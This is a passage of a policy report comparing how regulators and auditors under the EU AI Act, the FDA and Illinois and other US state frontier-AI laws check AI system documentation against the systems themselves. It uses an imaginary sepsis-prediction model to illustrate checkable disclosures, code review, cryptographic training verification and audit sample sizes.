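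AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure the product already needs. If a medical device maker has to use a notified body, that body assesses the AI in the same review. The 2026 amendments clarify that a manufacturer does not need a notified body just because its product contains high-risk AI. Where the product's own law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The amendments also removed machinery from this part of the Act, and the Commission will add equivalent AI rules to the machinery law by August 2028.

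The Commission can later make assessment by a notified body mandatory for other stand-alone systems. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. In the meantime, market surveillance authorities can investigate a system after it goes on sale, but the Act does not require them to examine every system. The Commission's AI Office usually takes over this supervision from the national authorities when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model.

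The FDA's arrangement is simpler because the agency's own staff usually read the submission. The company pays the agency a fee and doesn't choose its reviewer, whereas a European developer can usually choose its notified body. FDA inspectors also visit manufacturers, at intervals that depend on risk, but they mainly check whether a company follows its procedures for designing products and handling complaints.

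California and New York do not require an outside check of the framework. Two law firm summaries, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), identify the independent audit as the main feature that sets Illinois apart. Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) divides the work into an audit of compliance and an assessment of the company's internal controls.

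The auditor has to measure the developer against both the statute and the developer's own framework. The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the statute, which requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose a company's framework promises that staff will test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons, and they skip the test for one model. The company has then violated Section 10, even though the statute never mentions that test. Section 10 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a thorough auditor would have to compare at least some of the company's public claims with its evidence.

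The auditor has much less scope to criticise the framework's standards. Section 10 requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards but does not set how strict they must be. A company that sets its danger threshold far too high, publishes it and sticks to it could pass on that point. The auditor can recommend better ways of ensuring compliance but does not have to assess whether compliance would keep people safe. The law therefore provides for verification with very little validation, and it gives companies the same reason as Malta's rules do to promise little.

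Auditors in Illinois need relevant expertise, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Unlike Malta's guidelines, the statute does not explicitly ban auditors who recently consulted for the same client, though the auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest.

### What the checker can see

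A notified body starts with documents. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires it to examine the technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where needed. It can ask the developer for more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons.

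Reviewing documents before testing protects trade secrets and saves money when the documents are good. Its weakness is that a notified body runs its own tests only if the documents leave it dissatisfied, which is less likely when inadequate tests are described well than when good tests are described badly. The name of the certificate it issues, "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", reflects this reliance on documents.

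Annex VII lets a notified body enter the premises where the developer designs and tests its systems, and requires it to audit the quality management system periodically. During these audits, it may run additional tests on certified systems. If the training data fail the Act's requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. An assessor with enough time and skill could compare the document with the system quite closely, but it is unknown how many will do so.

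Market surveillance authorities have similar access to documents and data, and they can also obtain source code. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they can do so only if the code is necessary for judging whether the system complies, and if tests based on the developer's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. Malta's auditors, by contrast, read the code routinely.

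This order makes some sense for machine learning, but it works badly when a system has an undisclosed function. If the program that ranks job applicants also sells their details, the authority would probably need a tip from an employee or a complaint from an applicant before it had reason to ask for the code.

FDA reviewers see what the company submits and can ask it questions, which may delay authorisation until the company answers. They do not normally receive the source code or try out the software. They rely on test protocols and reports, which can be very detailed for a riskier device. A reviewer can spot a test that didn't cover a requirement, or a study with too few elderly patients, but would find it hard to tell if a company misreported what happened.

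The Illinois auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The statute doesn't mention running the model. An auditor could argue that testing is necessary to check a claim about the model, but a developer might reply that records of its own tests are enough.

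The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods and the information it was based on, so readers should be able to tell whether anyone examined a model. They will see the report only after the developer has redacted trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted report, although the statute accounts for cases in which they sometimes hold a full one.

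### When the document has to change

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan at the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a notified body issued the certificate, the developer must tell it about any change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose, and the notified body decides whether to do a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

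Under the Act, a system that continues to learn needs no new assessment for changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, a developer of recruitment software might state that the model will learn from new applications each month, and explain how it will keep error rates for men and women within certain bounds.

Under the 2026 amendments, a system that was on the market before the new dates is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design. A developer that lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the deadline can keep selling identical units. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private recruitment program that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the documentation rules for years. It is unclear whether retraining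 it on new data would count as changing its design, so developers have a reason to launch early and then describe later changes as minor.

The amendments also cover buyers who change a system's purpose. If a company turns an email filter into a tool for screening job applications, it takes over the legal duties of a developer. The original developer then has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Most developers will probably add this restriction to their terms.

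In the United States, the maker of a device already on the market generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, Congress has let companies get some changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker of the stroke program might propose to retrain it on scans from new hospitals and to release each new version only if it misses no more strokes than the last one on a fixed set of test scans.

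The FDA has to authorise the plan, whereas most European developers of stand-alone systems will approve their own descriptions of future changes. Vagueness in a Maltese blueprint works in the developer's favour, but in an American company's change plan it gives the FDA grounds to refuse the plan. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company makes the changes and runs the tests itself, so the benefit depends on whether it follows the plan.

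In Illinois, large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. A substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, but the framework describes how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough, so the developer can influence how often it has to report.

### What a false statement costs

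artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* has the EU's scale of penalties. A developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from a notified body or national authority faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaching a developer's main duties can cost up to €15 million or 3%. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the limits would be €20 million and €60 million. For small firms and small mid-caps the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €50,000 for a misleading answer.

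The fine for misleading information applies only to replies to authorities, so an authority must first ask for the document. A false claim in a self-assessed document that no authority has requested is not covered, though the developer could still face the larger fine if the falsehood means that the documentation or the system breaks the Act. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company gives correct and complete answers during an inspection that the Office has formally ordered.

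An American device maker that knowingly makes a false statement to the FDA on a material matter commits a federal crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A prosecutor has to prove that the person making the statement knew it was false, so an honest but badly mistaken description usually leads to correction rather than prosecution. For the most common type of device submission, the company also has to certify that its information is truthful and accurate and that it has left out no material fact. The FDA can refuse to rely on data from a company it no longer trusts, which could hurt a firm with many products more than a fine would.

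In Illinois, a large developer that makes a prohibited false statement, skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Since the audit rule covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, the penalty for a first violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

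Only the attorney general can seek these penalties in Illinois, and private individuals cannot sue under the statute. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that private individuals cannot sue under New York's statute either, and that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties in California. None of the three states gives users anything like Malta's rule that the plain-English description prevails over the code.

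### How often an outsider compares document and system

| | EU AI Act (high-risk AI) | FDA (medical devices) | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Technical documentation, nine points | Requirements, risks, architecture and tests; design specification for riskier devices | Company-wide safety framework and a report on each model | Same as California and New York |
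| Who checks it | Usually the developer; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | FDA staff | No independent auditor required | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
| What the checker can see | Documents and data; the model only as a last resort | The submission and answers to questions; normally no code | Not applicable | Materials "reasonably necessary"; no explicit right to run the model |
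| What prompts a new check | Substantial modification, unless planned | Significant change, unless in an authorised plan | Not applicable | The next annual audit |
| Maximum penalty for a false statement | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading replies | Prison for knowing falsehoods | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these laws requires an outsider to run every system and compare its behaviour with the developer's description. For most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, and for frontier models in California and New York, no outsider has to make any comparison before release. The FDA examines far more products than the other regimes, but its reviewers mostly compare one set of company documents with another. Notified bodies can go beyond the documents if the documents don't satisfy them. Illinois will require an annual audit, mainly of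 whether a company followed its procedures. The auditors and the companies that hire them will decide whether to test any models.

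## What the document should disclose about a machine-learning system

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists nine topics that a developer must cover, but a developer could cover them all without making a statement that a test could disprove. A statement is checkable if its readers can agree in advance on what result would prove it wrong. Such a statement usually needs a number, the conditions in which the number holds and the version of the system it describes.

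### Where the list comes from

Researchers had worked out much of what to disclose before lawmakers required it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) borrowed an idea from the electronics industry, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. They wrote questions for dataset creators: why they made the dataset, how they collected the data, whether it is a sample of something larger, what is missing, and which groups of people it contains. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They mainly wanted to make creators think and to help other people choose suitable data, and they warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

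Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, serve a similar purpose for trained models. A card describes the model's intended use, its performance and limitations, and the characteristics for which performance may vary. Arnold and colleagues modeled their FactSheets, also from 2019, on suppliers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard, and added information on origin, safety and security. In 2020, Raji and colleagues published a framework for internal audits, which a company carries out on its own systems.

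*Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, compares formats like these with the AI Act. Most of the formats cover data well, but few cover the system as a whole, and most neglect monitoring and human oversight. This is probably because many of their designers were thinking of published datasets and models, whereas a hospital or an employer buys software with screens, alerts and a manual.

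Two recent templates follow the Act more closely. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), wrote a guide to technical documentation as part of a trial with companies. It explains point by point what a developer should write, though it is not binding and predates the 2026 amendments to the Act. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers separate templates for data, models and applications. The application document refers to the other two instead of repeating them, so each team can write about the part it knows.

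### A sepsis model, described twice

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that flags adult inpatients likely to develop sepsis within six hours. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The product and all its figures are imaginary.

The most important figure is sensitivity, the share of true cases that the software flags. If 100 patients develop sepsis and the software flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 0.90. The table shows each design document entry as a cautious developer might write it, then in a form an auditor could check.

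| Disclosure | Vague entry | Checkable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and excluded uses | Helps clinicians detect sepsis early. | Once an hour, estimates the risk that an inpatient on a general ward will develop sepsis, as defined in Appendix A, within six hours. No use under age 18: the software refuses the record. Not for intensive care or maternity wards. |
| Technique and reasons | Uses advanced AI. | Boosted decision trees with 42 inputs. In our trials, at the same number of alerts, the trees and a neural network each caught 92% of cases and logistic regression caught 85%. We chose the trees because staff can see which inputs raised a patient's score. |
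| Data sources and gaps | Trained on large, diverse, high-quality data. | 61,000 adult admissions to three city hospitals, 2021–2023, including 2,440 with sepsis. No rural hospitals. One hospital has no lactate results before 2022. |
| Performance | Over 95% accurate. | Sensitivity of at least 0.90 at the stated threshold (0.15), with false alarms for at most 15% of patients without sepsis. Latest test: 12,000 admissions to a fourth hospital in 2025. Flagged 442 of 480 cases, with 1,382 false alarms. Patients over 80: 103 of 120 cases. |
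| Risks and safeguards | We manage risks in line with best practice. | Staff may take silence as reassurance, so the screen never shows "low risk". Staff may ignore frequent alerts, so the software sends at most one per patient every four hours. |
| Operational limits | Results depend on data quality. | Rejects any record that lacks a heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature or oxygen level from the past four hours. Shows "No score: vital signs missing" and logs the rejection. |
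| Human oversight | A clinician stays in control. | Alerts go to the nurse in charge, who records within 30 minutes whether a doctor will examine the patient. The software cannot order tests or drugs. The ward manager can switch it off. |
| Third-party components | Built on industry-standard tools. | Appendix B lists 31 software packages with their versions. Another company's language model, version 4.1, finds mentions of infection in doctors' notes. We tested it on 2,000 notes but have not seen its training data. |
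| Version and planned changes | We continually improve the model. | This document describes version 2.3. We retrain every six months with the same inputs, and release a new version only if it meets the performance entry on fresh data from at least two hospitals. |

### Purpose, technique and data

Hospitals use the purpose entry to decide where they can install the software, regulators use it to decide which rules apply, and auditors use it to decide which patients to test the software on. How an auditor checks an exclusion depends on whether the software enforces it. The software refuses patients under 18, so an auditor can test that exclusion by submitting the record of a 17-year-old. The exclusion of intensive care is only an instruction to hospitals, so an auditor would have to search their logs to find out whether they follow it.

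AESIA also wants developers to list foreseeable misuses and state where a system's answers are unreliable. One of its examples is a chatbot that helps adapt lessons for secondary school pupils. If the developer trained it for mathematics and science but not for language and history, they should state this in the document.

Appendix A matters as much as the entry that refers to it. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient has sepsis and when it began. If the document doesn't fix a definition, the developer can choose one after seeing the results.

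Knowing which technique a system uses helps an auditor predict how it might fail and judge whether a simpler method would have done as well. For example, boosted decision trees add up the results of many small flowcharts, while logistic regression is a much simpler formula. AESIA asks for a list of the experiments behind the choice of model and the reasons for the choice of inputs. In its example of a model that controls an insulin pump, the developer uses blood sugar, pulse and blood pressure but leaves out blood oxygen because it is difficult to measure accurately.

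An auditor who has the data can rerun the sepsis developer's comparison and see whether logistic regression catches only 85% of cases. The stated reason for choosing trees over the neural network is harder to check, because the real reason may be that the company's engineers knew trees better.

A rural hospital would learn from the data entry that the developer trained the model only on city patients, and it might ask for a trial on its own records before buying. The entry also gives an auditor details to check against the training files, which words like "diverse" and "high-quality" would not. The auditor can count the admissions, check the dates and look for the missing results for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe illness.

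AESIA asks developers for a sheet for each dataset that explains what its labels mean, since a column headed "AGE" could hold a patient's age now or their age when the disease began. It also asks them to explain why they deleted any outliers, which are values far from the rest, and to keep a sample of what they deleted. A developer of a sepsis model who removes extreme readings as probable errors may be removing data from the sickest patients.

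The developer can list only the gaps it knows about, and some gaps cannot be found by examining the data. If none of the three hospitals recorded patients' ethnicity, neither the developer nor the auditor can tell from the records whether the model works equally well for every ethnic group.

### Performance

The document should state the sensitivity the software must reach and a limit on false alarms, both at the same threshold. A claim of "over 95% accurate" is not enough, because only 4% of the patients in the test had sepsis. Software that never raised an alert would be correct for 96% of them, but its sensitivity would be zero. A sensitivity figure alone is not enough either, because software that flagged every patient would score a perfect 1.

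A hospital can use these numbers to estimate how much work the alerts would create. In the test, the software flagged 1,824 patients over a year, or about five a day, and about one in four of them had sepsis. One ward manager may find this well worth the extra work, while another may expect the nurses to start ignoring the alerts.

The rules for counting alerts can change the result as much as the model does. An alert after doctors have begun treatment is of little use, so the document should state that a case counts as flagged only if the alert came in the six hours before the sepsis began. It should also specify how to count false alarms. A patient who stays ten days receives 240 hourly scores, so the false-alarm rate per score will look far lower than the rate per patient.

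In the same test, the software flagged 103 of the 120 cases among patients over 80, a sensitivity of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for everyone else. Part of that gap may be chance, since 120 cases is not many. But even the checkable entry doesn't state whether the minimum of 0.90 applies to each age group or only to all patients together, so the developer could claim to have met the minimum and an auditor could reasonably disagree. A better entry would name the groups and set a minimum for each.

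AESIA asks developers to state the lowest acceptable values for their measures. If a developer can't guarantee them, it must describe how it will warn users that the system may have to stop. Besides the date and signatures that Annex IV requires, every test record should give the versions of the data and the system, so that auditors can tell whether the developer tested the product it is selling.

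Developers should also explain their trade-offs. In another of AESIA's examples, a system decides which families receive public aid, and its developer accepts a slight increase in wrong approvals to avoid refusing families who are entitled to help. The sepsis developer makes a similar choice with its threshold of 0.15. Raising it would give nurses fewer false alarms but miss more cases of sepsis. The document should give the results at two or three other thresholds, so that a hospital can judge whether it would make the same choice.

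### Risks, limits and oversight

A hospital uses the risk entry to decide whether it can accept the danger that remains after the safeguards. When the developer pairs each risk with a specific safeguard, an auditor can test whether the safeguard is in place. In this case, the auditor can check every screen for a "low risk" message and try to trigger two alerts for one patient within four hours. Establishing that the safeguards work is much harder. The absence of an alert may reassure nurses even if the screen shows nothing, and only observation on real wards would reveal that.

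AESIA wants developers to describe errors that they can foresee but have not eliminated. For example, the aid system might refuse an eligible family because the family's details are incomplete or unlike anything in the training data. An operational limit can prevent some of these errors by stopping the system from answering when required information is missing.

The sepsis model's main limit is that every record must contain recent vital signs. The document should state this condition, how the software responds when a record doesn't meet it, and what it records in the log. An entry such as "Results depend on data quality" would not tell the hospital what quality is good enough. With the specific entry, an auditor can delete the temperature from a test record and check whether the software responds as described. AESIA similarly wants the document to describe which checks cause the system to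 discard an input and how the system records accepted and discarded inputs.

Rejected records can also distort the performance figures. Suppose the software rejected the records of another 40 patients who developed sepsis during the test, and the developer left them out of the count. Sensitivity is then 442 out of 480, or 0.92. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity is 442 out of 520, or 0.85, which is below the promised level. A developer could improve its published results just by making the input check stricter. The document should state what share of records the software rejected and how the test counted them.

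The design document should name the person who receives the alert and state what that person has to do and what the software cannot do by itself. "A clinician stays in control" is too vague to check because it could describe almost any arrangement. With the specific details, a hospital can decide whether it has enough staff, and an auditor can check the software's permissions and use the log to find out how often nurses responded within 30 minutes.

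AESIA wants the people who oversee a system to know its typical failures, with examples, and to understand automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions too much. A document can't make a tired nurse question an alert, but if the log shows that nurses dismissed nearly every alert within two seconds, the oversight the document describes probably isn't happening on the ward.

### Components and versions

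The list of third-party components is one of the easiest entries to check, because an auditor can compare it with the packages installed on the server. A hospital's security staff can use the list to decide whether a newly discovered flaw affects the hospital. The list also shows which parts of the system the developer may be unable to explain.

For a model from another company, AESIA asks for the reasons for using it, its version, a reference to its documentation and any changes the developer made. The document should also state whether the supplier built the model to the standard expected of high-risk systems. Often the developer won't know, and the document should say so. The sepsis developer admits that it has not seen the language model's training data. This is much more useful than leaving the subject out, because it gives the auditor a reason to test that part of the system harder.

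Developers need to test the whole system as well as each component. Lucaj and colleagues discuss a model that traces customers' outlines in photographs so that an online shop can recommend clothing sizes. The model does slightly worse for some body shapes, and its errors may grow as the result passes through the rest of the system, so the developer should probably test the whole system on those body shapes too. In the sepsis product, a language model that overlooks infections recorded in one hospital's style of note-taking could lower the scores of that hospital's patients.

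All the other entries are true only of a particular version of the system. Lucaj and colleagues therefore want developers to keep each version of the documentation unchanged, so that people can later reconstruct the system as it was. AESIA wants a record of each update with its date, its purpose, the test results before and after, and the parts of the documentation that changed. In its example, two large companies ask for faster software for deciding on promotions, and the improvement leads to changes in the list of software libraries, the user instructions, the architecture diagram and the description of the tests. A developer who thought of the update only as a speed improvement could easily have left all four out of date.

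The sepsis entry on planned changes lets a hospital decide whether to accept new versions automatically. It requires fresh test data for each release because test data become less informative with repeated use. If the developer tries twenty models on the same 12,000 admissions and keeps the best, that model may have scored highest only by chance.

### What the sample documents leave out

MDIA's sample blueprint describes a fictional Digital Health Platform, which combines patients' records with data from wearable devices and uses AI to predict health problems. The platform's developer applies for the highest level of assessment and lists AI among the areas to be assessed.

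Much of the sample can be checked. Main functions should load in under two seconds, and the platform should be available 99.9% of the time. The developer's tests covered 87% of the code, against a target of 85%. All 120 integration scenarios, which test whether the parts work together, passed. Of the 40 users who gave the developer feedback, 90% found the platform intuitive and easy to use.

None of these figures measures whether the health predictions are right. Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during testing. A test that loads the model and gets back any number covers the code involved, even if the number is wrong. Users can also find a false prediction intuitive. The sample claims "rigorous testing, validation" and continuous oversight for the AI itself, but it gives no accuracy figure, test set or threshold.

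The sample lists data breaches, downtime and changes in regulation as risks, but not wrong predictions. Its known issues and limitations cover matters such as old mobile phones and non-European languages. The sample also doesn't make clear who sees a prediction first. One passage describes the AI as support for healthcare providers' decisions, but another describes personal recommendations and warnings that seem to go straight to patients.

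The template MDIA supplies with the sample partly explains these omissions. It has sections for functions, architecture, tests, risks and logs, but none for training data, model accuracy or human oversight, probably because it has to serve every kind of digital product. The authority's 2019 AI guidelines did cover accuracy and training data. Its separate control objectives may fill the gap, and an assessor can ask for more. Still, the authority treats the blueprint as the definition of what it recognises, so a developer who followed the sample closely would submit a definition that includes the loading time but not the accuracy of the predictions.

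Samples from other organisations have similar problems. ETSI's sample model card, for a chatbot that answers questions about heart failure, lists four performance measures, including user satisfaction, but gives no results for any of them. The card is also inconsistent about where the chatbot finds its answers, with one table listing a database called ChromaDB and another listing FAISS. A careful reader can spot an inconsistency like this without access to the system, but would need access to find out which table is right.

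Lucaj and colleagues describe testing their application template on a construction-safety system in use on building sites, but according to the TechOps website, the same system is fictional. Their data example is more convincing because it comes from a real project. It documents skin-tone labels for photographs of an online shop's customers. A reader can quickly see that most of the customers have light skin, so anyone planning to use the data knows to check how well a model works for people with darker skin.

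A developer with a deadline is likely to start from one of these samples and may never add a heading that it lacks, even though the samples are teaching aids and nobody will use them to treat patients.

### How much detail, and for whom

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. When Lucaj and colleagues tried out their templates, some users worried about revealing intellectual property. The templates therefore suggest describing a model's type and architecture while leaving out business secrets, such as how the company fine-tuned it. This works for a document with many readers, but an auditor may need those details to find out why the sepsis model does worse for patients over 80.

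Most of the sepsis entries would give a competitor little help. Nobody can copy the model just by knowing that it caught 103 of 120 cases in one age group. Publishing that figure might reduce the company's sales, but a regulator has no reason to protect the company from that.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold some entries than others. AESIA wants the documentation to cover known vulnerabilities and the defences against people who corrupt training data or design inputs to fool the model. Publishing this would help attackers. Whether to withhold the threshold depends on the system, since spammers could use a filter's threshold to adjust their messages, but patients have no reason to evade a model that detects sepsis. A developer should have to justify each omission separately instead of declaring the whole document too sensitive to share.

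Too much detail can also make a document useless. AESIA's guide asks for the qualifications of the people in each role and for the type of connection between the system and other hardware, such as USB or coaxial cable. Some auditors will need this, but a developer who answers every question in full could produce hundreds of pages. An auditor could easily miss the result for patients over 80 in a document that long, and a company could use the length to hide it.

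ETSI concludes that a single document cannot meet every reader's needs. An auditor checking a recruitment tool for fairness needs details of its training data and its results for different groups, often in machine-readable form. A person whose data the tool processes needs a plain explanation of what happens to the data and how to withdraw consent. A notified body needs performance measures and the records of the conformity assessment.

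Developers usually write separate versions for different readers. In both of AESIA's main examples, the developer gives the notified body controlled access to the documentation and publishes part of it for users. The sepsis developer could give the auditor everything, including the training settings, the test files and a traceability register. The regulator could receive the table above with the reasons and test reports behind it. Nurses would need about a page explaining that the software is for adults on general wards, that it misses about 8 in 100 cases (14 in 100 among patients over 80), that about three in four alerts are false, and that the absence of an alert is very weak evidence that a patient does not have sepsis.

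Separate versions of the document can end up contradicting each other. After retraining the model, the developer may update the auditor's copy and forget the nurses' page, or the marketing department may change "misses about 8 in 100 cases" to "catches nearly all cases". A safer approach is to keep one master document with numbered statements and build the shorter versions from it, so that an auditor can trace every claim on the nurses' page to an entry with supporting evidence. For regulators, ETSI similarly recommends a table that links each requirement of the AI Act to the evidence in the documentation. Unlike Malta's traceability register, this table refers only to other parts of the documentation, not to the code.

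The auditor also has to read the short versions, because users rely on them. The short versions can safely omit the training settings and the list of software packages, but they should include the result for patients over 80. Otherwise, a hospital could install the software on a ward for elderly patients without knowing that it misses one case in seven there.

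## What a match between document and system proves

Suppose an auditor compares the imaginary sepsis software with every entry in its design document and finds no discrepancy. The match proves more for some entries than for others, because the auditor has to check different entries in different ways.

| Claim | How an auditor checks it | What a match can show |
|---|---|---|
| The software refuses records of patients under 18 | Read the code | The rule exists and, if the code is simple, always applies |
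| The developer trained the model on 61,000 admissions to three hospitals | Rerun the training, or part of it | The developer followed the stated procedure |
| The software flags at least 90% of patients who develop sepsis | Run it on a sample of patients | The claim is probably about right for similar patients |
| Predicting sepsis is a legitimate use of patients' records | Weigh the reasons for and against | Nothing, unless somebody makes that judgement |

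Some entries need more than one method. The one on human oversight, for example, takes both the code and the ward's logs.

### Reading the code

Code review is good at showing that a function exists. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) explains what computer scientists can and cannot learn about a program from its code. If the code treats every patient under 18 identically, the auditor needs to submit only one child's record to learn how the program treats the rest.

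Showing that a function is absent is much harder. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk. It came from a common programming mistake and went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. Leading commercial tools designed to find that type of mistake also missed it. Deliberately hidden functions are presumably even harder to find. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write code that does something malicious, such as miscounting votes, but looks innocent to other programmers. So if an auditor searches the sepsis software for code that copies patients' records to another company and finds none, that is some evidence that no copying takes place, but not proof.

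Mathematical verification of software can go further. An engineer states a property, such as "no record with an age under 18 receives a score", and proves that the program has it for every possible input. No general method can do this for all programs, but engineers can write a program to make the proof feasible, and Airbus has used such techniques on aircraft software. The proof would not protect a child whose date of birth the hospital had entered wrongly, nor would it establish the quality of the model's scores.

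### Rerunning the procedure

Kroll and colleagues focus mainly on "procedural regularity", which means that an organisation announces its rules in advance and applies the same rules in every case. They propose two cryptographic tools that let outsiders check this even when the rules are secret.

A cryptographic commitment lets an organisation keep a file secret, such as its program, and still be able to prove that the file hasn't changed. The organisation runs the file through a calculation that produces a short code and a key, then publishes the code, which reveals nothing about the file. If it later hands over the file and the key, anyone can confirm that the file is the original, because finding a different file that fits the code is practically impossible. A zero-knowledge proof lets others check secret material without seeing it. The organisation commits to its rules, the data in one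 case and the decision it reached, then proves that applying those rules to that data gives that decision.

The US State Department, for example, awards about 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year by lottery, and some applicants suspect it of favouritism. Under the proposal, it would publish commitments to its software and to the applications, help generate a random number that no single party controls, and prove that the software, run on those applications and that number, produces the announced winners. Applicants could check the draw without seeing anyone else's details. They still couldn't be sure that every application came from a real person, and Kroll and colleagues concede that ruling out fake entries is technically difficult.

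The sepsis company could publish a commitment to version 2.3 before any hospital installs it. If a patient later sued, a court could check whether the patient's score came from that version or from one the company had quietly substituted. Substitution is a realistic worry because, according to Kroll and colleagues, American polling places have used updated, uncertified voting software in place of the certified version.

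An auditor could check claims about how the sepsis model was trained by training it again. Training decision trees on 61,000 records takes little computing power, and the result should be almost identical if the developer recorded its settings and the starting value for any random choices. Nobody can afford to retrain a large language model this way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Such proofs are still too slow for large models.

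*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less demanding method. Software takes a digital fingerprint of the model before and after each training step, and another of the data used in that step. It links these records so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, and reruns a random selection of steps. If it reruns 1% of them, a single falsified step has a 99% chance of not being rerun, but if a developer falsifies 500 steps, the chance that none of them is rerun is less than 1%. For a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the method added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory required. That is low enough to be practical, though the largest models are far bigger. The method also assumes that developers can't tamper with a disguised program running on their own computers.

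Auditors can use such records to check whether a developer trained the model on its own test cases. If the 12,000 admissions in the sepsis company's latest test were also in the training data, the published sensitivity would be nearly worthless. But even a perfect record of training does not show that the data were good. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verifying training "hollow without credible claims about the data". If doctors at the three hospitals often recorded sepsis a day late, rerunning the training would reproduce their mistake.

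### How many patients an auditor needs

The developer claims a sensitivity of at least 0.90. An auditor can't establish the exact figure, only how well the software does on a sample, so the two of them have to agree on how large a shortfall the audit should detect. Suppose they choose a fall to 0.85. The usual formula for the number of true sepsis cases is:

n = [ (a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

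Here p₀ is the claimed sensitivity, 0.90, and p₁ is the lower one, 0.85. Setting a to 1.645 limits the risk of rejecting a true claim to 5% in a one-sided test. Setting b to 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall if it is real. Then (1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05 = 15.88, and its square is about 252.2, so the auditor needs 253 cases. The claim fails if the software flags 219 or fewer of them.

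Most patients don't have sepsis, so the auditor needs far more than 253 patients. In the developer's test, 4% had it, and at that rate the auditor would need about 6,300 admissions. At a hospital where only 2% have it, the auditor would need about 12,650. Somebody also has to establish which of those patients had sepsis, including the ones the software didn't flag, and that may mean paying doctors to read thousands of records.

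Each subgroup with its own promised sensitivity needs another 253 cases. If the developer promises 0.90 for patients over 80 and 2% of them develop sepsis, the auditor needs 12,650 patients over 80. The developer's test had only 120 cases in that age group, enough to detect a fall to 0.85 about half the time. The system caught 103 of the 120, which is below 0.90 but not by enough to reject the claim under the 5% rule. A developer could therefore make promises for ten subgroups at little risk, knowing that no auditor is likely to find enough patients to refute them.

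Even with 253 cases, software with a true sensitivity of 0.85 would pass about one audit in five. Passing also doesn't prove that the sensitivity is 0.90, because the auditor presumes the claim is true and looks for evidence against it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares this starting point to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. A regulator could reverse the burden and make the developer show that sensitivity is above 0.85. If the true figure is 0.90, the developer would need a similar number of cases, about 283, for an 80% chance of success. Too few cases would then usually lead to a fail, rather than the pass they usually produce when the auditor presumes the claim is true. For a medical product, putting the burden on the developer seems better, since it gives them a reason to collect more data.

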